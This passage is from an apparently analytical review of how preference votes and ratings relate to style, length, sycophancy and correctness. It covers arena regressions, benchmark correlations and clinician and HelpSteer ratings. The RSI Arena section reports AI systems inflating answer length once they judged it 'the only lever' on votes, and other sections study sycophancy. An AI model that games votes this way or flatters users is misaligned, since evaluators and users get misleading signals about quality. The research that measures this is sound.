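The first two columns use 137,113 votes and the last uses 127,092, because some answers lacked a language measure. The coefficient for bold text also drops within the smaller sample, from +20.4% with formatting features only to +11.0% with everything included, so the change of sample does not explain the drop. The association for lists almost disappeared and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

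Vocabulary has the largest positive coefficient in the full regression, but it may reflect more than style. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling the measure richness of vocabulary because technical and topic-specific words also raise it. An answer that names six medicines contains more distinct words than one that repeats "medication" six times, and is also more informative. When the researchers excluded capitalised words, a rough way to remove names, the coefficient fell only to +13.3%, so names alone don't explain it.

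The effect of length also varies widely around these averages. Among answers shorter than the median, each standard deviation of additional length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among answers longer than the median. That would make sense if very short answers tend to leave out something the user needed, while extra text adds less to an answer that is already long.

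Code blocks had almost no association with winning overall, but they raised the odds by 13.1% on coding requests and lowered them by 6.1% on writing tasks. The keyword rules that sorted prompts into tasks are unvalidated, so these two figures are tentative.

Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the full regression, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds when the user voted after one message and 3.1% when they voted after several. The figures for vocabulary were much closer, at 16.2% and 13.7%. Perhaps voters rely less on layout once they have seen more of each model's behavior. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different tasks or habits.

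Although the length and language measures barely improved the regression's accuracy, the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places from their unadjusted ranks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

These results are compatible because small changes in scores can change the rankings without changing the regression's accuracy. The regression classifies a vote correctly if it predicts the right winner, so lowering a predicted chance of winning from 58% to 53% doesn't change its accuracy. But many models have similar scores, so a small change in score can move a model past a dozen others.

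### Adjusted rankings against capability benchmarks

Scale AI presents its style controls as a way to make the ranking reflect "underlying capabilities", but it doesn't compare either version of the ranking with an outside measure of capability.

Style control on Compar:IA moved some models closer to the order their capability would suggest and others further from it. When Zilinskas and colleagues turned it on for the live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 fell from second to 28th. Many people would expect GPT-5.3 to be the stronger model. But Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the gap between them grew from 10 places to 15, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro has a much higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model capability.

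For a more systematic test, the researchers compared three versions of their own ranking with seven benchmarks. The Epoch index is the broadest, and the others include GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and SciCode (scientific programming). The researchers measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The brackets contain 95% intervals for the change from the unadjusted correlation.

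| Benchmark | Models | Unadjusted | Formatting held fixed | Formatting, length and language held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 (−0.079 to +0.054) | 0.635 (−0.199 to +0.005) |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 (−0.063 to +0.035) | 0.664 (−0.223 to +0.011) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 (−0.223 to 0.000) | 0.534 (−0.527 to +0.035) |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 (−0.485 to +0.097) | 0.358 (−0.412 to +0.272) |
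| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 (−0.367 to +0.209) | 0.303 (−0.806 to +0.182) |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 (−0.149 to +0.073) | 0.336 (−0.364 to +0.022) |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 (−0.314 to +0.199) | 0.539 (−0.192 to +0.549) |

Holding formatting fixed lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. Every interval for the change in correlation includes zero, though FrontierMath's barely does under the formatting adjustment. The results therefore provide no evidence that adjustment brings the ranking closer to capability, and no firm evidence that it moves the ranking further away. The seven declines are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because many of the same models appear in several of the comparisons.

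Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium 2508 has a matching entry in the Epoch index, so the test can't show whether their large moves were improvements.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with LMArena's, which come from other people's votes. Holding formatting fixed raised all four correlations by 0.008 to 0.072, but again every interval includes zero. The full adjustment lowered all four.

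Even a precise version of this test can show only which ranking better predicts benchmark scores, not whether the adjustment removes a bias. Suppose voters reward bold text for no good reason, and stronger models happen to use more of it. The voters' bias would then make the unadjusted ranking agree better with the benchmarks, and removing it would lower the correlation.

### A second test, with ten models

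In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI systems the same base model and had each one train a chatbot from it. Conference visitors and people online then compared the ten chatbots in blind votes. NVIDIA's own chatbot, trained from the same base model, served as a reference. The researchers also measured each chatbot's benchmark progress, which is the share of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's chatbot that it closed on a typical benchmark.

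The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length, and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Style control reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores of the ten chatbots from 365 points to 208.

Style control had almost no effect on agreement with the benchmarks. The Spearman correlation between a chatbot's score and its benchmark progress was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when scores move much closer together but stay in the same order.

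The sample is too small to detect a moderate difference between the two versions. The scores are based on 795 votes and ten chatbots, and with ten chatbots, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above about 0.65. Both correlations are higher than that, so the votes seem to contain some information about capability.

Presentation affects benchmark scores too. GPQA Diamond requires a final line in a set format. One chatbot left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, which is a poor measure of how much science it knows. The two benchmarks that agreed best with voters (0.95 and 0.85) use an LLM judge to grade chat answers, and such judges may share the voters' tastes.

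In a second stage, the ten AI systems received the votes on their own chatbots and had three more days to improve the chatbots. One system concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its instructions and training data to encourage longer answers. Another selected training material with a reward model that, by the system's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as length did.

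The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained changed most. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled score rose by 172 points relative to NVIDIA's chatbot, but its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points. If the adjustment removed the whole effect of length, length alone could not have produced this gain in score. The longer answers may have been more complete, which is likely given that a fifth of the earlier ones were under 150 characters. Or perhaps the four style terms captured only part of the effect of length.

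In this second stage, the correlation with benchmark progress was 0.19 without style control and 0.30 with it. This time the adjusted scores agreed slightly better with the benchmarks, but chance could easily have produced either correlation.

Style-adjusted scores estimate how chatbots would compare if they wrote in the same style, so people using two chatbots as they are may still clearly prefer one even when their adjusted scores are nearly equal. In the second stage, NVIDIA's chatbot scored 1,054 with style control, and the one that GPT-6 Astra trained scored 1,061. In a special round between the leading chatbots, however, voters chose NVIDIA's in 39 of its 65 battles with the Astra-trained one, which won 18. Some of these battles used web search and didn't count towards the scores.

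### What a regression on votes can establish

A regression on votes can show that a feature predicts winning after accounting for which models wrote the answers, and how much a model's rank depends on that feature. It can't show how much people care about style in general, because the coefficients vary between datasets. In Chatbot Arena's 2024 votes, the coefficient for length was about eight times the one for lists. RSI Arena used the same formula, but in its first stage the coefficient for lists (0.29) was larger than the one for length (0.17). In its second stage, length had the larger coefficient (0.39, compared with 0.22 for lists). RSI Arena's small samples account for some of this variation, but its models and prompts were also different.

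A pooled coefficient also averages over people who may want different things. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for each of 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes on Chatbot Arena. The correlation between a person's ranking and the overall one averaged only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, but 0.43 on the same votes with Elo ratings, which are updated after every contest.

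Gârbacea and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence that individual preferences diverge from the overall ranking, but the data seem too sparse to support that. Someone who casts 25 votes on 20 models sees each model two or three times on average, so their personal ranking would be erratic even if everyone had the same tastes. The large difference between the two methods also suggests that much of the divergence is noise. People surely differ to some extent, but the Compar:IA data can't show how much, because they don't identify which votes came from the same person.

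Like Chatbot Arena's regression, none of these includes a measure of whether the answers were right. The citation labels in Search Arena come closest, but they record only whether a page supports a claim. More votes would make the coefficients more precise but would not add a measure of correctness.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings together, so readers can see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment. They also propose that arenas randomly vary the formatting of otherwise identical answers. If formatting mainly helps people who have little other information to judge by, it should change more votes after a single message than in a longer conversation.

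## What preference datasets reward when features are found or labelled by machine

A regression tests only the features that researchers already suspect matter, such as bold text, so it can miss preferences nobody has thought to test. A script also cannot count some qualities, such as truthfulness and flattery. To get around these limits, some researchers use language models to search for whatever differs between the answers, and others use them to label each answer for qualities on a prepared list.

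### Finding features without a list

*What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues, analyses seven preference datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena. Their software first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result contains information about how the answers differ, but a person can't interpret any single number in it.

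A sparse autoencoder makes the difference readable. It is a neural network that converts its input into a code and then tries to reconstruct the input from that code. Here the code has 32 numbers, called features, and is "sparse" because only about four are nonzero for a typical pair. With so few nonzero features, the network has to use them for differences that recur across the dataset, such as one answer having lists and the other plain paragraphs. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.

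The features are still unnamed, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the difference in a short phrase. A smaller model then applies the phrase to 300 other pairs. If its labels don't correlate significantly with the feature's actual values, Movva and colleagues drop the feature.

Only the last step uses the votes. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

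$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

where $z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient $\beta$ is the feature's association with winning at a given difference in length.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call the differences between answers within a dataset's pairs its *measurable preferences*, and the differences that predict which answer people choose its *expressed preferences*. If both answers in every pair have the same tone, the votes can't show whether people care about tone.

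The preferences that a dataset reveals depend on which models wrote its answers. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with "diverse values", so the answers differ in topic and outlook but are fairly consistent in style. A weak preference about tone in Community Alignment could therefore simply mean that tone hardly varied. Similarly, a dataset whose answers are nearly always correct can reveal little about how much people value correctness.

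The features had an average AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model, but the gap varied widely between datasets. On Chatbot Arena the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so a short list of describable differences predicted votes almost as well as a model trained for the purpose. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic published in 2022, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789.

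Even the reward model's score may not be the limit of what is predictable. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models for HH-RLHF four extra inputs: length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt. The AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. (Their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Movva and colleagues, who filtered the data differently.)

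### What Chatbot Arena voters rewarded

| Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs where it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| Claims it can generate images instead of admitting it can't | −3 points | 9% |
| Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 points | 9% |
| Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 points | 22% |
| Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |

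Each figure is the win rate of the answer with more of the feature minus the win rate of the answer with less. The +19 for formatting therefore means that the more formatted answer wins roughly 59.5% of the time, 9.5 points above an even contest, and the other wins roughly 40.5%. A refusal wins about 34% or 35% of the time.

The regression also controls for less than the arena regressions do. It controls for length but not for which models wrote the answers. If stronger models use more Markdown, as Zilinskas and colleagues found on Compar:IA, some of the 19 points may reflect better answers. It also tests each feature separately, so when features tend to occur together, the same votes can count toward the estimated effect of each.

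The effect of refusals on votes is hard to classify as either style or correctness, and style control would not remove it. Movva and colleagues found that the refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often supplied unsafe content, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the other answer. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, a reward model trained on the data improved from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing scores 25%. The same change to the votes raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 points in a recalculated ranking and moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

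### When datasets disagree

The autoencoder finds different features in each dataset, so Movva and colleagues used a language model to label 10,000 pairs from each dataset for one shared list of features. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Chatbot Arena and on Reddit, where the labels come from users' upvotes, but less likely on HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators strongly disliked it. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, whereas Arena voters preferred answers that did not.

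A developer who trains on a mixture of these datasets therefore combines labels that reward opposite behaviour. An estimate of how much style matters on Arena also can't be applied to crowdworkers, because even the direction of the effect may differ.

Annotators of the same dataset also disagree. In Community Alignment, prose answers had a win rate 48 points lower than answers with lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred prose.

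A feature's name can also suggest the wrong reason for a preference. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. When a beginner asked for help building a website, for instance, the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of having one. A reward model could still learn from these labels to penalise any mention of sustainability.

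### Why the method leaves correctness out

None of these results can be used to estimate how much of a preference label reflects correctness, because Movva and colleagues left out prompts with objectively correct answers. They kept ambiguous cases, and answers to open-ended prompts can still contain false statements, but the study mostly describes preferences about style, tone and content on prompts with no objectively correct answer.

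The feature about generating images comes closest to measuring correctness, since a text model that claims it can generate images is usually wrong. Its effect of −3 points is small, and only seven of the 22 named features on Arena had a statistically significant association with winning. This result doesn't show that voters tolerate false claims, because the feature covers one unusual kind of falsehood and the dataset lacks the questions where errors are easiest to identify.

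Restoring the missing prompts might not help much, because the autoencoder works from the answers alone, and an answer such as "Paris" can be correct for one question and wrong for another. Errors have no consistent appearance across a dataset, so a method that looks for recurring differences between texts is poorly suited to finding them.

### Preferences as written principles

In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers according to a written list of principles. Inverse Constitutional AI, a method by Findeis and colleagues, tries to recover such a list from preference labels. A language model reads individual pairs of answers and proposes principles that could explain each choice. The software then groups similar proposals, tests them on the data and keeps the ones that perform best.

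Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features and the top ten principles for each dataset. With length held fixed, 43 of the 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles significantly predicted the votes. None of the principles for Chatbot Arena mentioned Markdown or unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues developed the feature method themselves, but not every result favoured it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, eight of the ten principles remained significant when both sets were in the same regression, compared with four of the ten features.

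The principles are easier to read but often vaguer. For example, one principle for Arena was that an answer "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". A model asked which answer does this will probably choose the one it rates higher overall, in which case the principle will predict votes without explaining why people cast them.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it. Researchers had already suspected that preference labels encourage sycophancy.

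In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 qualities, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. They then fitted a regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these labels, using a prior that shrinks weak effects toward zero. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

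Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive qualities, though not always the most predictive. Truthful answers also won more often, other things equal. No single quality changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so even the strongest would raise a 50% chance to only about 56%.

A user's beliefs are often correct, however. If a user says the Earth orbits the Sun, an answer that matches that belief is also right. The regression includes truthfulness as a separate term, but it doesn't distinguish agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong.

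Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) make that distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They took up to 50,000 examples from each of Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. A language model first sorted the claims into categories including valid, false, contested, unsupported and impossible to verify. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it.

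| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties on agreeableness are the most common result in all three datasets. When the two answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These percentages don't control for length or the choice of models.

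Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena fits the second part less well, since the gap there was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for invalid claims about morality or other people. In HH-RLHF the corresponding gaps were 14.5 and 3.4, and in Community Alignment 4.1 and −2.3. The researchers report any category with more than 100 pairs and give no margins of error. With 100 pairs, the standard error would be about 7 points, so the exact figures for small categories deserve little weight.

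They also counted two kinds of mistake. When exactly one of two Arena answers strongly challenged a valid claim, voters chose the other answer 74% of the time. When exactly one failed to challenge a claim that needed correction, voters chose that answer 55% of the time.

So Arena voters did punish one kind of error. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a strong challenge is conspicuous, while an answer can make the first mistake just by not challenging a claim. Arena voters are also judging responses to their own claims. They can recognise a bad correction when they are right, but when they are wrong, they will usually think the answer that agrees with them is correct. A vote for that answer may be a sincere attempt to reward correctness, but it would look the same in the data as a vote for flattery.

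### How far to trust a model's labels

Anyone who runs the same script gets the same count of bold text, but a label such as "agreeable" depends on the model that assigns it, as did the tone labels in Chatbot Arena's sentiment analysis.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues regraded many of the Arena and HH-RLHF pairs with two more language models. Any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, with ties allowed, for only 54% to 61% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.29 to 0.41. Yet the overall gap was positive for every grader in all three datasets: 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. So the direction of the average gap is fairly secure, although the labels for individual pairs are unreliable. Random grading errors would also make a real preference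 look smaller than it is.

At least two of the three graders must be less accurate on the preference data than the grading method's test result suggests. On 299 test answers, the method agreed with the majority of three of the researchers 92% of the time about whether an answer agreed inappropriately. All 24 disagreements were cases that the model flagged and the majority did not. If every grader were that accurate on the preference data, no two of them could disagree on more than 16% of answers, but they disagreed on 22% to 29%. The test also covered only this yes-or-no judgment, whereas the main result depends on which answer is more agreeable.

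Movva and colleagues rely less on a language model's judgment in their main analysis, because the autoencoder produces the feature values and the language model only names the features. A name can still fit its feature only loosely. With 300 test pairs and 32 features, a description can pass their significance test with a correlation of about 0.18, although they report that most descriptions fit well. They also compared the features with the reasons that Community Alignment's annotators had written for their choices. A language model judged that at least one of a pair's four strongest features matched the written reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random features.

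A labelling model's label for an answer may not match how people perceive it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that current work does not evaluate human perception. A reader might see only politeness in an answer that a grader classifies as implicit validation.

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers without an answer key, so its truthfulness labels reflect which answer it judged more truthful. If GPT-4 tends to rate confident or well-organised answers as more truthful, the regression will attribute some of the effect of style to truthfulness. If GPT-4 and the crowdworkers miss the same errors, false answers that GPT-4 labels as more truthful and the crowdworkers prefer will count as evidence that people prefer the truth.

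## Datasets in which raters scored correctness and preference separately

Another way to bring correctness into the regression is to have voters rate each answer for accuracy and other qualities, as well as choose between the two. Researchers can then compare the weight of accuracy with that of length or clarity, which ordinary arena votes don't allow. They can also count how often people choose the answer they rated less accurate.

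An accuracy rating is still an opinion, so if a rater misses an error, neither the rating nor the preference vote will reflect it. So this design can show how much the errors people notice affect their choices, but not how many errors they overlook. Most researchers who use it ask for ratings on a scale, though Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, drew up a list of specific errors for annotators to judge.

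### Clinicians' votes on medical answers

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 votes by at least 736 clinicians on the MOOVE platform. The clinicians compared 13 language models' answers to medical questions, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They also rated answers on several criteria from −2 to +2, where −1 means a notable problem that could mislead and −2 means a severe failure.

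To find out what drove the votes, Elhassan and colleagues used the 5,168 comparisons that had complete data, about a fifth of the total. They sorted the possible influences into three groups:

- the clinician's ratings for accuracy and harmlessness, which they call the "true safety signal"
- refusals and escalation (referring the case onward), which a script detected from the wording
- length and the clinician's ratings for clarity and completeness, which they call the "surface signal"

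They then fitted one logistic regression per group and another with all the features. To compare them, they used McFadden's pseudo-R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell(\hat\beta)}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell(\hat\beta)$ is the regression's log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the choices the clinicians made. $\ell_0$ is the same sum for a model with no features, which here gives every answer a 50% chance. A pseudo-R² of 0 means the features predict no better than a coin toss, and the value approaches 1 as the predictions become both confident and correct.

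Pseudo-R² isn't intuitive, so the last column of the table converts each value to a probability. A regression that assigned this probability to the clinician's actual choice every time would have the same pseudo-R².

| Features in the regression | Pseudo-R² | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
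| All features | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues express each of the three figures as a share of their sum. Accuracy and harmlessness make up 48.3% and the surface features make up 51.6%, so they conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the preference than safety does.

### The overlap between accuracy and surface features

Those shares overlap heavily. The separate figures add up to 1.139, which exceeds both the full regression's 0.731 and the maximum possible value of 1. The surface features can predict much of what accuracy and harmlessness can predict, so both shares include that part.

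Elhassan and colleagues don't calculate the overlap, but one can get it from their figures by subtraction if one ignores refusal and escalation, which contribute almost nothing. The gain from adding one group to the other is the part that only the added group can explain.

| Part of the fit | Calculation | Pseudo-R² | Share of the full regression's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only accuracy and harmlessness explain it | 0.731 − 0.588 | 0.143 | 19.6% |
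| Only surface features explain it | 0.731 − 0.551 | 0.180 | 24.6% |
| Either group explains it | 0.551 + 0.588 − 0.731 | 0.408 | 55.8% |

So about 56% of the explained fit is shared between the two groups. Accuracy and harmlessness would account for 75% of the explained fit if all of that overlap came from them, and 20% if none of it did. The 48% figure falls within that range, but the regressions don't make it more likely than any other value there.

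The split also depends on how Elhassan and colleagues sorted the features. They count completeness as a surface feature, whereas Wang and colleagues put it on the same axis as correctness in the HelpSteer3 guidelines. The HelpSteer3 choice seems more natural in medicine, where an incomplete answer can be dangerous, such as one about chest pain that doesn't mention when to call an ambulance. Elhassan and colleagues list omitted red flags among the errors that can lead to serious harm. The surface group is ahead by only 0.037, so moving completeness to the other group could easily reverse the order.

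Part of the overlap could come from a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences their ratings of individual qualities. A clinician who likes an answer because it is well organised may also rate it as more accurate, and one who spots a serious error may rate the answer as less clear. Elhassan and colleagues found that answers with failing scores for accuracy or harmlessness also scored worse on every other criterion. This fits a halo effect, but it also fits the simpler explanation that bad answers tend to be bad in several ways.

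Elhassan and colleagues repeated the analysis for each specialty with at least 100 comparisons. The share for accuracy and harmlessness ranged from 33.6% in urology (556 comparisons) to 45.9% in internal medicine (519). They take this to confirm that expertise doesn't keep raters from being swayed by fluent writing. However, these shares are normalised in the same way, and without the full regression for each specialty, nobody can tell how much of each share is overlap.

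### How often clinicians chose the less accurate answer

Checking whether clinicians voted against their own ratings is a more direct test. The table gives the result for each criterion. Elhassan and colleagues report how often clinicians had rated the chosen answer worse and how often they had rated it no better. The other figures can be calculated from those two.

| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated equal | Chosen answer rated lower |
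|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Uncertainty management | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

In Elhassan and colleagues' data, clinicians who rated one answer more accurate than the other chose that answer about 97% of the time (61.0% of all votes, out of 63.1%). For harmlessness, the figure is 93%. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no more accurate in 39.0% of votes and no less harmful in 46.0%, and say that these votes carry "no positive safety signal", but in nearly all of them the clinician rated the two answers equal on that measure.

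Accuracy can't decide a vote when the ratings are equal, so the 39.0% reflects how often the models differ more than it reflects what clinicians value. Some ties may also hide small differences, because two answers can both deserve a +1 without being equally accurate.

These results fit poorly with the claim that clinicians are drawn to persuasive but less accurate answers, but they don't rule it out. If clinicians chose on style and then rated their favourite as more accurate (a halo effect), their votes would almost never contradict their accuracy ratings. Having one group of clinicians vote and another rate accuracy would separate these explanations.

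Elhassan and colleagues also report that accuracy was among the criteria on which clinicians agreed least with one another. So the 97% shows that clinicians vote in line with their own view of the facts, but another clinician might have rated the same two answers the other way round.

### Why a preferred model can still fail often

Elhassan and colleagues make a better argument about whole models, which is that a vote only compares two answers, so it can't show that both are unsafe. In their data, 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) failed on accuracy or harmlessness. Clinicians could still pick a winner in each pair, but the winner would often be wrong too, and a ranking of models built from those votes would not show how bad the answers were.

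Their comparison of models is harder to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B was the most preferred of the 12 models in their main table, but it also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, at 18.0% of ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second in preference and failed in only 7.2%, while Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to last despite failing in only 6.8%.

These models answered different questions. Each specialty chose the models relevant to its work, and clinicians tested some models on electrocardiogram images, where almost every answer failed. These image tasks raise a model's failure rate but needn't lower its preference score, because the model it is compared with gets the same image. GPT-4o, for example, failed on accuracy in 35.4% of all ratings and 53.3% of those for electrocardiograms, while Llama 3.3 70B had no image tasks and no accuracy failures. Llama also seems to have received few ratings,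 since the 95% interval for its average accuracy extends past the top of the scale.

A plot of preference against harmlessness failures also shows a correlation of −0.61, which the main table doesn't support. If this is a correlation with preference strength, preferred models fail *less* often, which is the opposite of the paper's message. If it is a correlation with rank number, where 1 is the most preferred, they fail more often. The table's figures give correlations of about −0.06 for preference strength and +0.11 for rank number, and with 12 models both are indistinguishable from zero.

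Other figures are also inconsistent. Elhassan and colleagues report harmlessness failures of 22.0% on short questions and 36.9% on long ones, although no model in the main table exceeds 18.0%. The model-level results are therefore much weaker evidence than the individual votes.

As a remedy, they propose reversing any vote in which the clinician rated the losing answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness, and then re-ranking the models. They report that this changes the ranking materially. In the 5,168 comparisons, however, this rule would reverse at most about 6% of votes (2.1% plus 4.0%).

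### Ratings from general annotators

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets apply the same design to everyday requests. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 annotators in the United States rated two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three of them rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, which served as the overall rating, and on four other attributes. The table compares how closely each attribute tracked helpfulness in this dataset and in its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023), which has 37,100 responses, each rated by one annotator.

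| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity of language | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

By these figures, preference depends almost entirely on correctness and hardly at all on verbosity. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more in the newer dataset because almost all of its responses are coherent, so coherence no longer distinguishes them.

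The 0.943 correlation between correctness and helpfulness is partly due to how the guidelines define them. A response gets full marks for correctness if it is accurate, leaves out no necessary detail and completes the task, and full marks for helpfulness if it is completely aligned with "the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". With definitions this similar, an annotator would struggle to score a response 4 on one and only 1 on the other.

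A halo effect, in which an annotator's overall impression of a response affects both ratings, may also contribute. After heavy filtering, agreement between two annotators rating the *same* attribute of the same response (a weighted kappa of 0.79 for both correctness and helpfulness) was lower than the correlation between the two attributes. A halo effect would produce this pattern, although the measures aren't strictly comparable and averaging several annotators raises correlations.

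The low correlation between verbosity and helpfulness can understate verbosity's effect, because it measures only whether helpfulness rises steadily with verbosity. If annotators dislike both very short and very long responses, the two effects can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. The effect of verbosity also depends on the question. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, "Yes or No?" The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3. Both get 4 for correctness, so the difference in helpfulness comes from presentation alone.

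### From ratings to choices

Helpfulness is a rating rather than a choice, but the same annotators also chose between the two responses after rating them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, report that the strength and direction of the preference had a correlation of 0.902 with the difference in helpfulness. (This doesn't combine with the 0.943 to give a correlation between correctness and preference, because the 0.943 compares responses across different prompts rather than within pairs.)

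The annotators could not declare a tie unless both responses were too bad to compare. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so people can have preferences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record. Similarly, equal accuracy ratings in the MOOVE data may hide a real difference.

Response order may also have affected preferences. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They also gave the second response the higher helpfulness rating more often, by a similar margin. Either stronger models wrote more of the second responses, which the researchers suggest is possible, or order influenced both the ratings and the choices. If order influenced both, adding the ratings to a regression would not remove the bias.

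About half of the written reasons in HelpSteer3-Preference contain words linked to correctness, but this share also depends on how much people write. Wang and colleagues note that the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference are more than twice as long (483 characters on average, against 215 in HelpSteer3-Preference) and mention every attribute more often. The multilingual reasons in HelpSteer3 are shorter than average and mention every attribute less often. An annotator who writes only one sentence may leave out correctness even if it influenced the choice.

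### Arena votes with errors labelled by a model

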